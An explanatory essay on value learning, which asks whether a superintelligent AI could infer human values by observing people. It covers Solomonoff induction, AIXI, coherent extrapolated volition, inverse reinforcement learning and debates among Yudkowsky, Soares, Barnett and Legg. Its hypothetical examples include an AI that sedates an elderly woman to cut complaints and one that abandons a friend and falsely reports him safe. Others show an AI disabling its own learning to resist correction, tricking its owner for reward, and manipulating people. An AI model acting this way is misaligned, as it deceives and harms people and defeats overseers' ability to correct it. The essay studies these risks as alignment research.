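# Whether a superintelligent AI could learn human values by observing people

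## What does learning human values from observation mean?

Value learning is the idea that an AI system could work out from data what people want or judge good, without programmers having to specify it by hand. The data might be recordings of people's behavior, their answers to questions, or their corrections of the system's mistakes. Most of the discussion concerns *superintelligence*, which the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, defines as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Some researchers hold that a superintelligence would learn human values almost automatically, because values shape what people do and a good enough observer of people would have to take account of them. Other researchers agree that it would learn them, but think this settles very little.

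Suppose an AI has watched every recorded human life, and a woman asks it to look after her mother. The mother is eighty-four and lives alone. She has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because she believes they make her dizzy, but she tells her doctor that she still takes them. The AI could plausibly predict all of this, including the words she will use with the doctor and how long her daughter will stay angry after finding out. The claim that an AI can do this is a claim about *prediction*.

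The daughter needs more than forecasts. Her mother could stay at home, with her garden and some risk of a bad fall, or move to a care home, where she would be safer but quite possibly miserable. For a machine to weigh these options, someone must obtain from it a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a score people would endorse. Obtaining this function is called *value specification*. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) explains that an AI's understanding of human values isn't enough for this, because the AI might lie about them or stay silent, leaving people without a function to use.

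Suppose the function exists and gives a very low score to a future in which the mother sits sedated in a chair. An AI that chooses plans to minimize complaints to the office may still sedate her. It has predicted her misery correctly and will report the low score to anyone who asks, but it doesn't use that score to choose its plans. Whether an AI acts on the function depends on its *motivation*, which accurate forecasts and scores don't establish.

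### Who disputes which claim

Much of the disagreement over whether AI will "learn our values" is between people defending different claims, some about what AI will understand and others about what it will want. Some readers took *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an early essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a forecast that machines would fail to understand people. In May 2024 he added a note at the top saying that this reading was false, and that the essay was about the complexity of what a superintelligence must be made to want, not about what it could predict. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the same distinction in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), noting that people did not give up contraceptives when they learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

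In a 2023 dispute over what the language model GPT-4 had shown, Barnett argued that the people at MIRI should have become more optimistic. His argument concerns only value specification. He grants that they never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and he does not say that current systems care about human values.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have doubts about specification. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a language model may contain a concept of goodness. They doubt that this concept drives the model, or that it matches real goodness closely enough for a superintelligence to pursue it safely. There is hardly any disagreement about prediction by a superintelligence, but there is some about how good the function has to be. Barnett's standard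 is the judgement of an ordinary person, while Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a function that something far more capable than a person will maximize as far as it can.

### The parts of an agent

A *world model* is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen, including what people will do. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In the textbook picture an agent combines them. For each action $a$ open to it, the agent takes the probability of every outcome $o$, multiplies it by that outcome's utility, and adds up the results:

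$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. $P$ comes from the world model and $U$ is the utility function. In the mother's case, a good year at home might score 10, a year with a bad fall −40 and a year in the care home 3. If the chance of a fall at home is one in ten, staying there comes to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. That is more than 3, so the agent leaves her where she is. If the fall scores −80 instead and the forecasts stay the same, staying at home comes to 1, so the agent moves her.

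A *reward function* is similar to a utility function, but it scores states or actions as they occur, such as one point for each day without an accident, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The difference rarely matters to this subject. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring a utility function from human behaviour, treats the two as interchangeable so long as either can depend on the whole history. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. A camera can record part of a person's policy, namely what they did in the situations that arose, but a learner has to infer their utility function.

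In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect more computing power and data to improve a system's predictions ($P$) without determining its utility function ($U$). Anyone can check a forecast against what happened. If developers score a system by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, honest forecasts score best on average. For an event that happens eight times in ten, a system that reports 80% loses an average of 0.50 per forecast (in natural logarithms), and one that reports 99% loses 0.93. Systems that have the same information and improve under this score therefore tend towards the same forecasts. There is no such check for $U$. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies, roughly, that an agent which pursues outcomes without waste behaves as though it had beliefs and a utility function, but the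 theorem doesn't restrict which utility function, so systems whose forecasts agree can still pursue different outcomes.

Prediction is harder to separate from planning in a working system than in theory. Very good prediction requires experiments, and experiments require planning, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

### Why learn values instead of writing them down

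Programmers could in principle skip the learning and write $U$ themselves. Yudkowsky uses the example of a burning building to argue that they would fail. Your mother is trapped inside, and you own a device, the Outcome Pump, that makes whatever you specify come true. You can't instruct it in English, so you score outcomes by her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch leaves something out, such as her health, her state of mind, whether the family dog may die in the rescue, or how much saving her is worth if she has eighteen months to live. Yudkowsky grants that the full set of judgements is finite, since a finite brain makes them, but argues that its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that would produce it, is still large.

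Soares gives the general reason, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about those. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a curious and creative machine should seek observations that reveal new, quickly learnable regularities. Soares points out that the machine could score well more easily by building devices that encrypt very regular data, watching the output for a while, and then revealing the key to itself. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell saw a real case in hardware when their genetic algorithm, which was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

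Getting most of the list right might not be enough either, because a single omission can matter a great deal. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They do not expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely have held the system back until they had finished.

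Soares proposes specifying values indirectly, much as people can train a program to pick out cats in a video even though nobody can write a rule that does so. Nick Bostrom discusses the same approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the book, programmers would define what counts as valuable only implicitly, and the AI would try to achieve it using its best current understanding while working to understand it better. Barnett thinks the complexity of human values proves that AI must learn them, but doesn't prove much about how hard they will be to learn. That seems a fair reading of the burning building example on its own. But complexity also matters for motivation, since a complicated goal is harder to instil exactly than a simple one.

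### Present values and reflective values

"Human values" can mean what people now choose and say, or what they would endorse after reflection, with true beliefs. A learner needs to know which of these it is supposed to learn. Suppose a woman wants to stop taking her tablets because she thinks they make her dizzy. If the tablets have nothing to do with her dizziness, she wants to stop in the first sense, but in the second sense she wants to keep taking them, because she wants to stay well and would take them if she knew.

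Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes a person's *decision* from their *volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, so handing him box A does not really help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together, insofar as those wishes agree. His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes three ways to extrapolate one person's volition: giving them more facts, letting them consider more arguments, and letting them know themselves better. As an example of the third, someone might campaign to outlaw green shoes out of what he believes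 is goodness of heart, then change his mind after a printout of his emotions shows mostly bitterness towards people who wear them.

"Coherent" limits what the AI may do with the result. Nearly everyone, after reflection, would presumably still want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so the rule isn't a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for the extrapolated wishes to block an action than to require one.

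Yudkowsky named three quantities that should make the AI more cautious. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky does not recommend the scheme for anybody's first advanced AI.

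Reflective values are hard to learn by observation because nobody can observe the people we would become. A world model could still forecast what the mother would say after ten years of good information and hard thought, but somebody would first have to decide which information and what kind of thought. Soares warns that a superintelligence searching for arguments people would accept on reflection may find some that are invalid but extremely persuasive, and that showing them to a person to find out which they are may make that person's judgment unreliable. Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* pointed out that someone who hears one convincing moral argument and not another may end up with different goals, in which case there may be no single reflective answer to find. One of them hoped that, without outside pressure, people's considered values would still cluster around what they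 hold most important now, but nobody in that exchange had evidence either way.

The ambiguity also contributes to the dispute about specification. Barnett reads the burning-building essay as being about the judgements an ordinary person would make, and treats coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal to hope for, not the minimum needed for survival. On that reading, a machine that judges outcomes about as well as a sensible person has nearly reached the target. If the target is instead the values people would hold after reflection, matching a sensible person's judgement is not enough, because that person doesn't readily know those values either.

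### Watching, asking and accepting correction

*Watching* means inferring values from what people do. Its best-developed form is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Soares describes how this can go wrong. A man asks an AI to take his friend into hiding. The AI could instead abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources this saves to make the man's life nicer, and report that the friend is safe. The betrayal looks better if the AI judges outcomes by what the man sees and hears. The AI has to learn that he cares about his friend's actual safety, which he may never observe.

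Asking people questions can settle what their behaviour leaves unclear, provided the AI asks the right ones. Soares imagines a system that has learned from examples of happy people and asks what else matters. It spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and its operators lose interest long before it asks whether happy-looking figures need brains. Every question also affects the person who answers it, so an AI could steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agent* instead estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating. This avoids a utility function over outcomes but depends heavily on predicting the overseer's considered judgement.

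*Correction* happens after the AI has some values, perhaps wrong ones, so it requires the AI's cooperation. For example, a system that gives a high score to a world full of smiling animatronic dolls may predict that more training data would lower that score and lead it to make fewer dolls. That outcome is worse by its current values, so it may remove its own learning mechanism if it can. Soares calls a system without this incentive *corrigible*, and in 2015 he knew of no complete design for one.

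It matters, too, what the AI takes a correction to be. *Superintelligence 21* has an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner, which pursues the signal itself, would want to hear the word as often as possible, by trickery if need be. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something else that it cares about, and would gain nothing from a trick that made the clue less reliable. On the guide's account of Bostrom's chapter, such an agent might hold probabilities over possible worlds $w$ and, for each world, over which utility function is the correct one. It would choose the action with the highest value of

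$$\sum_w P(w \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid w)\,U(w)$$

Unlike the textbook agent, which has a fixed utility function $U$, this AI has to find out what $U$ is. It can improve $P(w \mid a)$ in the ordinary way, by watching people and checking its forecasts against events. $P(U \mid w)$ determines how strongly a skipped tablet, or the word "friendly", counts in favour of one utility function over another, and the designers have to supply at least a starting point for it before the AI watches anyone.

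## Why would an ideal predictor come to model human values?

An AI that watches people should get better at predicting what they do. How accurate could its predictions become, and would it have to model what people value to make them that accurate? The clearest answers are about an imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, invoked this ideal predictor in 2008 when he argued with Yudkowsky about what a superintelligent machine would understand.

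### A weight for every possible explanation

The predictor receives a string of bits, $x$, and has to give a probability that the next bit is a 1. The string can encode anything, such as a novel or a year of footage from a street camera. Solomonoff assumed only that some computer program produces it. He treated every program as a possible explanation and gave shorter programs more weight. The result is the *universal prior*:

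$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\ \text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. Each weight is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit, so $M(x)$ is the probability that a computer running random code prints something that begins with $x$.

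To predict, divide one such number by another:

$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Whenever a bit arrives, the predictor discards the programs that printed the other bit and keeps the relative weights of the rest. This procedure is called *Solomonoff induction*. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) credits half of the idea to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every explanation that fits the evidence, and the other half to William of Ockham, who favored the simplest.

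Which program is shorter depends on the programming language. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. A code with one letter per object gives each of them 1/3, and neither code is more correct. For general-purpose computers, the difference is limited, because each can run the other's programs after reading a translator. If the translators are 500 bits long, the weights that two computers give to the same string differ by a factor of at most $2^{500}$. That factor is enormous, but it doesn't grow with the amount of data, so enough data will outweigh it.

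### How many mistakes the predictor can make

If the source is itself a 1,000-bit program with no randomness, the predictor will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a trillion bits. It predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. At the start, the total weight of all the programs is at most 1. Each time the predictor is wrong, every program that predicted the wrong bit drops out, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. After $n$ mistakes, at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The true program never drops out, and its weight is $2^{-1000}$, so $n$ cannot exceed 1,000.

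Real sources include some randomness, and there the best anyone can do is to give the right probabilities. Write $\mu$ for the true probabilities and $K(\mu)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes them. Solomonoff proved that, apart from a constant that depends on the choice of computer,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

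where $x_{<t}$ is everything before bit $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the strings the source might produce. The left side is the total squared error over all time. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. Missing the true probability by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to it, so on average the predictor can be that far off on at most about 34,700 occasions, ever.

The proof uses the fact that the universal prior includes the true source among its explanations, so $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. Sunehag and Hutter call this property *dominance*. It implies that the logarithm of the predictor's probability for the whole history is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ below the logarithm of the true probability. A gap of size $g$ between the two probabilities for a single bit adds, on average, at least $2g^2$ to this difference. The expected sum of the squared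 gaps is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2/2$, which is the bound.

An ideal predictor doesn't need to know in advance what process generates its observations. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter requires only that the process be computable, and people meet that condition if physics is computable.

### AIXI, a predictor that acts

Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, adds choice to prediction. At each step it takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. It looks ahead to a final step $m$ and chooses

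$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big(r_t + \cdots + r_m\big) \sum_{q\,:\ q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program for a whole environment, which takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards AIXI would receive. The last sum adds the weights of all the environments that fit the history so far and one possible future. The bracket is the total reward in that future. The remaining sums average over what AIXI doesn't control. Each $\max$ represents AIXI choosing the best action at a later step, and $\arg\max$ picks the best action to take now.

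Suppose one step remains and only two environment programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. AIXI gives the shorter one four times the weight. Going left earns 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing otherwise, and going right earns 10 if the longer one is correct and nothing otherwise. Left scores 4 × 1 and right scores 1 × 10, so AIXI goes right even though it considers the shorter program more likely to be correct.

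AIXI has no comparably strong guarantee. Hutter reports that error bounds for it are difficult to prove, and in 2000 he had only a weak one for a very limited setting. Part of the difficulty is that an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so one that always turns right never finds out what was on the left. A passive predictor finds out whether every forecast was correct.

If a person supplies the rewards, AIXI has to predict what that person will do. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic, Rob, and an invented defender, Xia, considers programmers who press a punishment button whenever AIXI approaches danger. Rob objects that AIXI would learn what the programmers believe to be deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If it correctly predicted that they would overlook some exotic threat, it would expect no punishment for approaching it. His objection is about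 safety, but it relies on AIXI modelling human judgement very closely, including the gaps.

### The argument from prediction to values

The argument from these results to human values is roughly that what people want affects what they do, and what they do appears in the data. A single want can also affect many different acts. A daughter who is afraid of her mother falling will phone more often, look up stairlifts, argue with her brother and turn down a job abroad. A program that describes the fear once and derives all four behaviours from it is shorter than one that encodes each separately, and it will also better predict a fifth that hasn't been observed. Since the universal prior gives more weight to short programs and the data eliminate inaccurate ones, the predictor's forecasts should approach those of a program that takes account of what people want.

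The prior gives a longer program less weight, so it has to predict the data better to overtake a shorter one. Suppose one program includes 2,000 bits about what the daughter cares about, and predicts each of her yes-or-no choices with 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten. A second program is identical except that it omits those bits and gives each choice even odds. The shorter program starts with $2^{2000}$ times the weight. Each choice she makes then favours the longer program by 0.53 bits on average, so the two have equal weight after roughly 3,800 choices. After another twenty, the longer program has about 1,600 times the weight of the shorter one. If those 2,000 bits also help to predict her brother and her neighbours, fewer of her own choices are needed.

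Legg made a related argument in the comments under *Magical Categories*, an essay in which Yudkowsky (2008) attacked a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then giving the result to more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Legg agreed that the goal was too shallow, but he held that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions, which in Solomonoff induction and AIXI come from the preference for short programs. He therefore thought a superintelligent machine would be able to tell a smiley face from a happy person, even if its goal led it to make smiley faces.

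Yudkowsky's essay also contains a counting argument. There are $2^{65536}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into "smile" and "not smile". An astronomical number of these ways would fit any set of labelled examples that people could realistically collect. He illustrates this with a story, which may be a legend, about an army neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. One commenter replied that a learner can prefer the simplest rule that fits the examples, and another asked whether tanks or clouds were simpler.

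I think the tank story is a poor guide to the universal predictor, which has no labels and no single rule to find. It has to predict every pixel, so it must predict both tanks and clouds correctly. The ambiguity about which concept is meant returns when someone tries to pick out one concept, such as human values, from the predictor's world model.

### The comparison with physics

Some defenders of value learning compare it to the discovery of physical law. Suppose people meet a friendly, intelligent alien species that has its own values and typical errors and will answer any question. Thousands of gifted researchers study the aliens for generations. It would be strange if the researchers never understood reasonably well what the aliens want. If that understanding were impossible even in principle, it would be hard to explain how one person ever understands another. The researchers work much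 as natural scientists do, by observing, guessing at causes and testing the guesses. Solomonoff induction describes natural science mathematically, so perhaps a similar description exists for working out an agent's values.

The comparison works well for forecasts. A theory of the aliens that predicts their next ten thousand decisions deserves some trust, just as a theory of the planets would. But someone who has predicted every decision still has to work out which ones expressed what the alien wanted and which were mistakes, a task with no equivalent for a physicist who has predicted every measurement. Later observations aren't labeled as one or the other. The researchers in the story would presumably ask the aliens and draw on their own sense of what a mistake is, but nobody has yet expressed that sense mathematically. Defenders reply that the universal prior was also once a vague intuition,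 and that its remaining dependence on an arbitrary choice of computer does little harm. This gives some reason to look for a mathematical definition of a mistake, but doesn't provide one.

### How much is there to learn?

The error bound grows with the length of the shortest description of the source, so the length of a description of human values matters. The genome sets a rough upper limit for the part people are born with. It has about three billion letters, each one of four, so at two bits per letter it holds about 6 billion bits. (People carry two copies, but these are so similar that the second adds little.) Whatever evolution built into human motives had to be encoded in those bits, and much of the genome has nothing to do with motives.

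Six billion bits is far more than anyone could write by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex, but it is modest for a predictor with a large record of human life. The plain text of about 1,250 novels of 100,000 words each takes up as much. Six billion bits would add at most 2.1 billion to the total squared error in the error bound. A world full of cameras and keyboards produces 6 billion bits of data very quickly.

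A genome builds a brain only with the help of chemistry, a womb and a childhood, so the ceiling applies to what a predictor still has to learn once it understands those. The ceiling also doesn't limit what culture adds, because the genome doesn't record norms such as whether a family expects daughters to take in their ageing parents. But children learn norms only from what other people say and do, which a camera or microphone could in principle record. Chance events in a person's development and private experiences are harder to learn about, because they shape what someone wants without appearing in the genome or in any public record.

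A predictor with a low total error can also still be wrong about the mother's values. The bound covers the whole stream, and most of the data in a video of her kitchen describes things like the wallpaper. A predictor could get nearly every bit right and still miss the few that depend on whether she would rather risk a fall or leave her garden. It couldn't keep making such errors indefinitely if choices like this kept coming up, but she may face this one only once.

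### The bound covers forecasts and nothing else

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't describe how programs work internally. Sunehag and Hutter note that when only the prediction matters, the chosen program represents that prediction and is "not really a hypothesis". The predictor also combines the forecasts of countless programs without having to choose one. We can therefore conclude only that the predictor will come to forecast people *as if* it modelled their values.

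An ideal predictor may even have less need for a concept of values than an ordinary one, because the universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. One candidate explanation of the mother's behaviour is a program, possibly a fairly short one, that contains the laws of physics and a starting state, computes the motion of every particle, and reads off what reaches the camera. It would predict the excuse she gives her doctor without any part that represents her wish to stop feeling dizzy, much as a simulation of gas molecules has no variable called "temperature". Her wishes would still be facts about the simulated brain, and someone who knew how to look could perhaps compute them. But Legg's step from short programs to deep abstractions is weaker than it looks, since a predictor with unlimited time can use physics alone. People use concepts like *wanting* because they can't track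 particles, and a real AI can't either, so it may need such concepts too.

The theorem's error bound also doesn't cover events that never happen, because it averages over strings that the source produces. Two programs could make the same predictions about everything the mother will ever do but different predictions about what she would do after ten years of reading medical journals. If she never reads them, the data will never distinguish the two programs. The preference for short programs may favour the better one, and probably often will, but the error bound doesn't guarantee that it will. This matters a good deal for reflective values, since hardly anyone carries out the reflection.

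### Values that leave no trace in the data

A predictor can learn only about values that affect what it observes. Yudkowsky's example in *Magical Categories* is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. He argues that a machine could not learn whether withdrawing it was murder from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. No Greek had ever been kept breathing in that condition, so the considerations that now divide people would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

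That argument is convincing for labelled pictures, but less so for a full record of Greek life that includes funeral speeches and quarrels over when a doctor should give up. The dispositions that would have shaped the Greeks' views on life support were already at work in those quarrels, so a good enough model of the people might extend to the new case. It might also extend wrongly, since the Greeks themselves could have disagreed about it. The Terri Schiavo case is easier for a present-day machine, because the court rulings and the arguments about them are part of its data. The same difficulty remains for choices that future technology will create.

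Legg and Yudkowsky then argued about how far this goes. Yudkowsky conceded that some structure is useful for prediction in general, but said that other categories make sense only to someone with particular aims. He gave the example of poisons, which don't form a natural chemical group because what they share is their effect on a complicated body. He thought that human morality was a similarly complicated machine, and that its boundaries would not show up in anything outside it.

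Legg answered that he had never seen hemlock and knew nothing of its chemistry, but knew it was poisonous because he had heard how Socrates died. In the same way, he argued, a superintelligent machine could learn what people consider right and wrong, and how this varies between cultures. He added that the machine need not adopt any of these values as a goal.

It seems clear that an ideal predictor would come to model people's present moral views. People constantly talk about moral categories, so the predictor doesn't have to rediscover them from chemistry or brain tissue.

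### Does a manipulator need to know what people would want on reflection?

Yudkowsky's main reply was that an unfriendly AI would form the categories it needs for handling people, and that these differ from morality. It would need to know what wins approval, which includes bribes, deception and appeals to religious authority as well as good conduct. If a drug makes people say yes, a model that left it out would predict badly. If the AI had to win over a thoughtful atheist, it would study how that person reasons about right and wrong. But it would have no reason to work out what the person would conclude with all the facts and a thousand years to think, because the person will never have either.

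He compared this to predicting the behaviour of Bob, who believes that a safe he can't open contains a diamond. To predict Bob, you need to know what he believes, but not whether the diamond exists. Similarly, an AI could predict religious believers by studying what they think about God, without doing any theology. On this view, what is "actually right", in the sense of where human reasoning would ideally end up, doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, so it plays no part in a model of behaviour.

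Legg replied that people are surrounded by moral talk. Soap opera characters face ethical choices, politicians explain what is fair, and friends discussing a break-up talk about who treated whom badly. He argued that anyone who wants to understand why people act as they do, whether to help them or to get rid of them, has to understand this moral talk. He also expected, though he called it more of an intuition, that the machine would read everything people had written about superintelligent machines, including the comment thread he was writing in, find the mistakes and work out where the arguments were heading.

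Neither side quite won the argument. Legg is right that the data include the question of what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky's essay on coherent extrapolated volition is part of the data, and a model needs some understanding of the idea to predict how philosophers will respond to it. The data also show many people reflecting in small ways, as when they learn that a belief was false and change their plans, or regret a decision and explain why. To predict whether the mother will go back to her tablets after her doctor shows her that they aren't making her dizzy, a model has to connect her beliefs with her aims in roughly the way reflection does. The safe is also an imperfect comparison, because the diamond is hidden from Bob, whereas the outcome of his own reflection depends largely on dispositions that a good model of him already includes.

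Even so, an AI could have the materials for an answer without having worked it out. Predicting what people will say about ideal reflection requires a model of their opinions, which may all be mistaken. Yudkowsky's point still holds in part, because predicting people doesn't require the AI to finish the reasoning, and no later observation would correct it if it reasoned badly. In the same comment, he conceded that an AI could learn most of the information it needs about morality by looking at people, and that the step from a predictive model to the idealised version might be short enough for programmers to take with a manageable amount of further learning. He only denied that an AI with other aims would take the step unprompted.

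### Predictors that have to run on a computer

No program can calculate $M(x)$ exactly, because that would require determining which programs will eventually print $x$, and there is no general way to tell a slow program from one that is stuck. Running all programs for longer and longer gives a rising estimate, but there is no way to tell how far it still is below $M(x)$. Hutter designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most time $t$ per step. Its computing time per step is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{301}$ times $t$ when $l$ is only 1,000.

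Practical approximations can do far less. Hutter describes one from 2011 that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without access to the rules. That is a real achievement for a general method, but modelling a family argument about a care home would be much harder.

A real system considers only a limited set of models, which changes the guarantee. If the true source is in the set and starts with weight $w$, the same proof bounds the total squared error by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/w)$. If the true source is missing, a system that mixes its models in this way will give the data a log-probability at most $\ln(1/w)$ below that given by any model in the set with starting weight $w$. A system whose models all leave out what the mother cares about would therefore forecast her about as well as the best of those models, which might be very well on most days.

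The true source is nearly always missing from the models a real AI can consider, because the AI is part of the world it is modelling. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising good reasoning by agents in this position, notes that they must rely on models that fit inside their environment. A complete model of a world that contains the AI would have to include the AI and its model. A real AI therefore has to compress. It can't simulate the mother atom by atom, and a short account of what she wants is one of the most efficient ways to predict her. The theorem no longer applies in full, but there is more reason to expect the AI to form something like a concept of her values.

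AIXI avoids the problem of fitting inside its world because it isn't part of the world it models. All its explanations are computable programs, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them can contain it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia replies that human brains are computable, so AIXI could predict people as well as anyone can. Rob accepts this but objects that a person who sees what brain damage or drugs do to others can conclude that the same would happen to them, and AIXI can't. It might watch an anvil crush a hundred machines like its own and still expect to go on observing and choosing after the anvil lands on it.

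This might not matter much for an AI that only watches strangers, but it matters more once the people being watched respond to the AI. Suppose a predictor publishes its forecasts, and a contrary teenager reads each one and does the opposite. Every forecast about him will be wrong, no matter how many the predictor makes. This doesn't contradict the limit on errors, because that limit requires a computable source, and the teenager's behaviour now depends on a predictor that no program can reproduce. AIXI can model ordinary reactions, since its environment programs take its actions as input. It can't adequately model a world that contains a second AIXI, or people who alter its code. If engineers plan to correct its mistakes by rewriting part of it, AIXI may predict their movements accurately but will still expect its later actions to come from the same unaltered reasoning.

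## Can observed behaviour show which acts are mistakes?

People often act against what they want. A man who means to save for his retirement spends the money on a motorbike, and a woman skips her tablets because of a false belief about them. An AI that took every act as a sign of what the person wanted would help people make such mistakes, so it has to separate aims from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation can't show which acts are errors, even to an AI that predicts a person perfectly and prefers simple explanations.

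### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Their model divides a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1, and represents what she wants. The *planner* $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how she gets from wanting to doing, including her intelligence, forgetfulness, false beliefs and weakness of will. If her policy is $\pi$, then

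$$p(R) = \pi$$

An AI can observe only $\pi$. Any pair that satisfies the equation is *compatible* with her behaviour, and the AI has to find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the AI knows her whole policy, including what she would do in states that never arise. An AI that knew this would have nothing left to learn from watching her. The assumption is stronger than what Solomonoff's error bound guarantees, since the bound covers only events that happen.

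### Rescaled rewards, too few environments and unknown errors

Researchers already knew of two ways in which behaviour can fail to determine a person's reward function. One is that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the best action stays the same.

The other arises when the AI has seen too few environments. A man who drives to work along the coast road may like the sea, or he may just like short journeys. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, give a general form of the problem. Whatever the true reward $r$ is, the following reward leads to the same optimal behaviour:

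$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $T$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $\beta$ discounts later rewards, and $h$ can be any function. The formula adds a bonus for arriving in a state and subtracts it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel. They stop cancelling if $T$ changes, so a self-driving car that learned $r_h$ in a city might drive badly in the country. Observing someone in more environments can fix this. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that the rewards can be determined, up to a constant, by watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics.

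Observing people in extra environments can reveal what they want only if we know how their wants lead to actions. Most work in the field assumes that people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption because people's errors are systematic. If we don't know a person's planner, the process that turns wants into actions, extra environments may not help. Whatever we assume the person wants, some planner would explain their behaviour in all of them.

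### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every reward function $R$ and every policy $\pi$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so it forms a compatible pair with any $R$. For example, a woman who feeds her cat every morning may love the cat, hate it or want something unrelated to it. For each of these motives, there is a planner that turns it into feeding the cat.

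Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and see the result as a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further assumptions. In statistical terms, the AI lacks a prior over planners. To calculate how likely $\pi$ is if she wants $R$, it must average over planners, but her behaviour doesn't reveal how probable each planner was to begin with.

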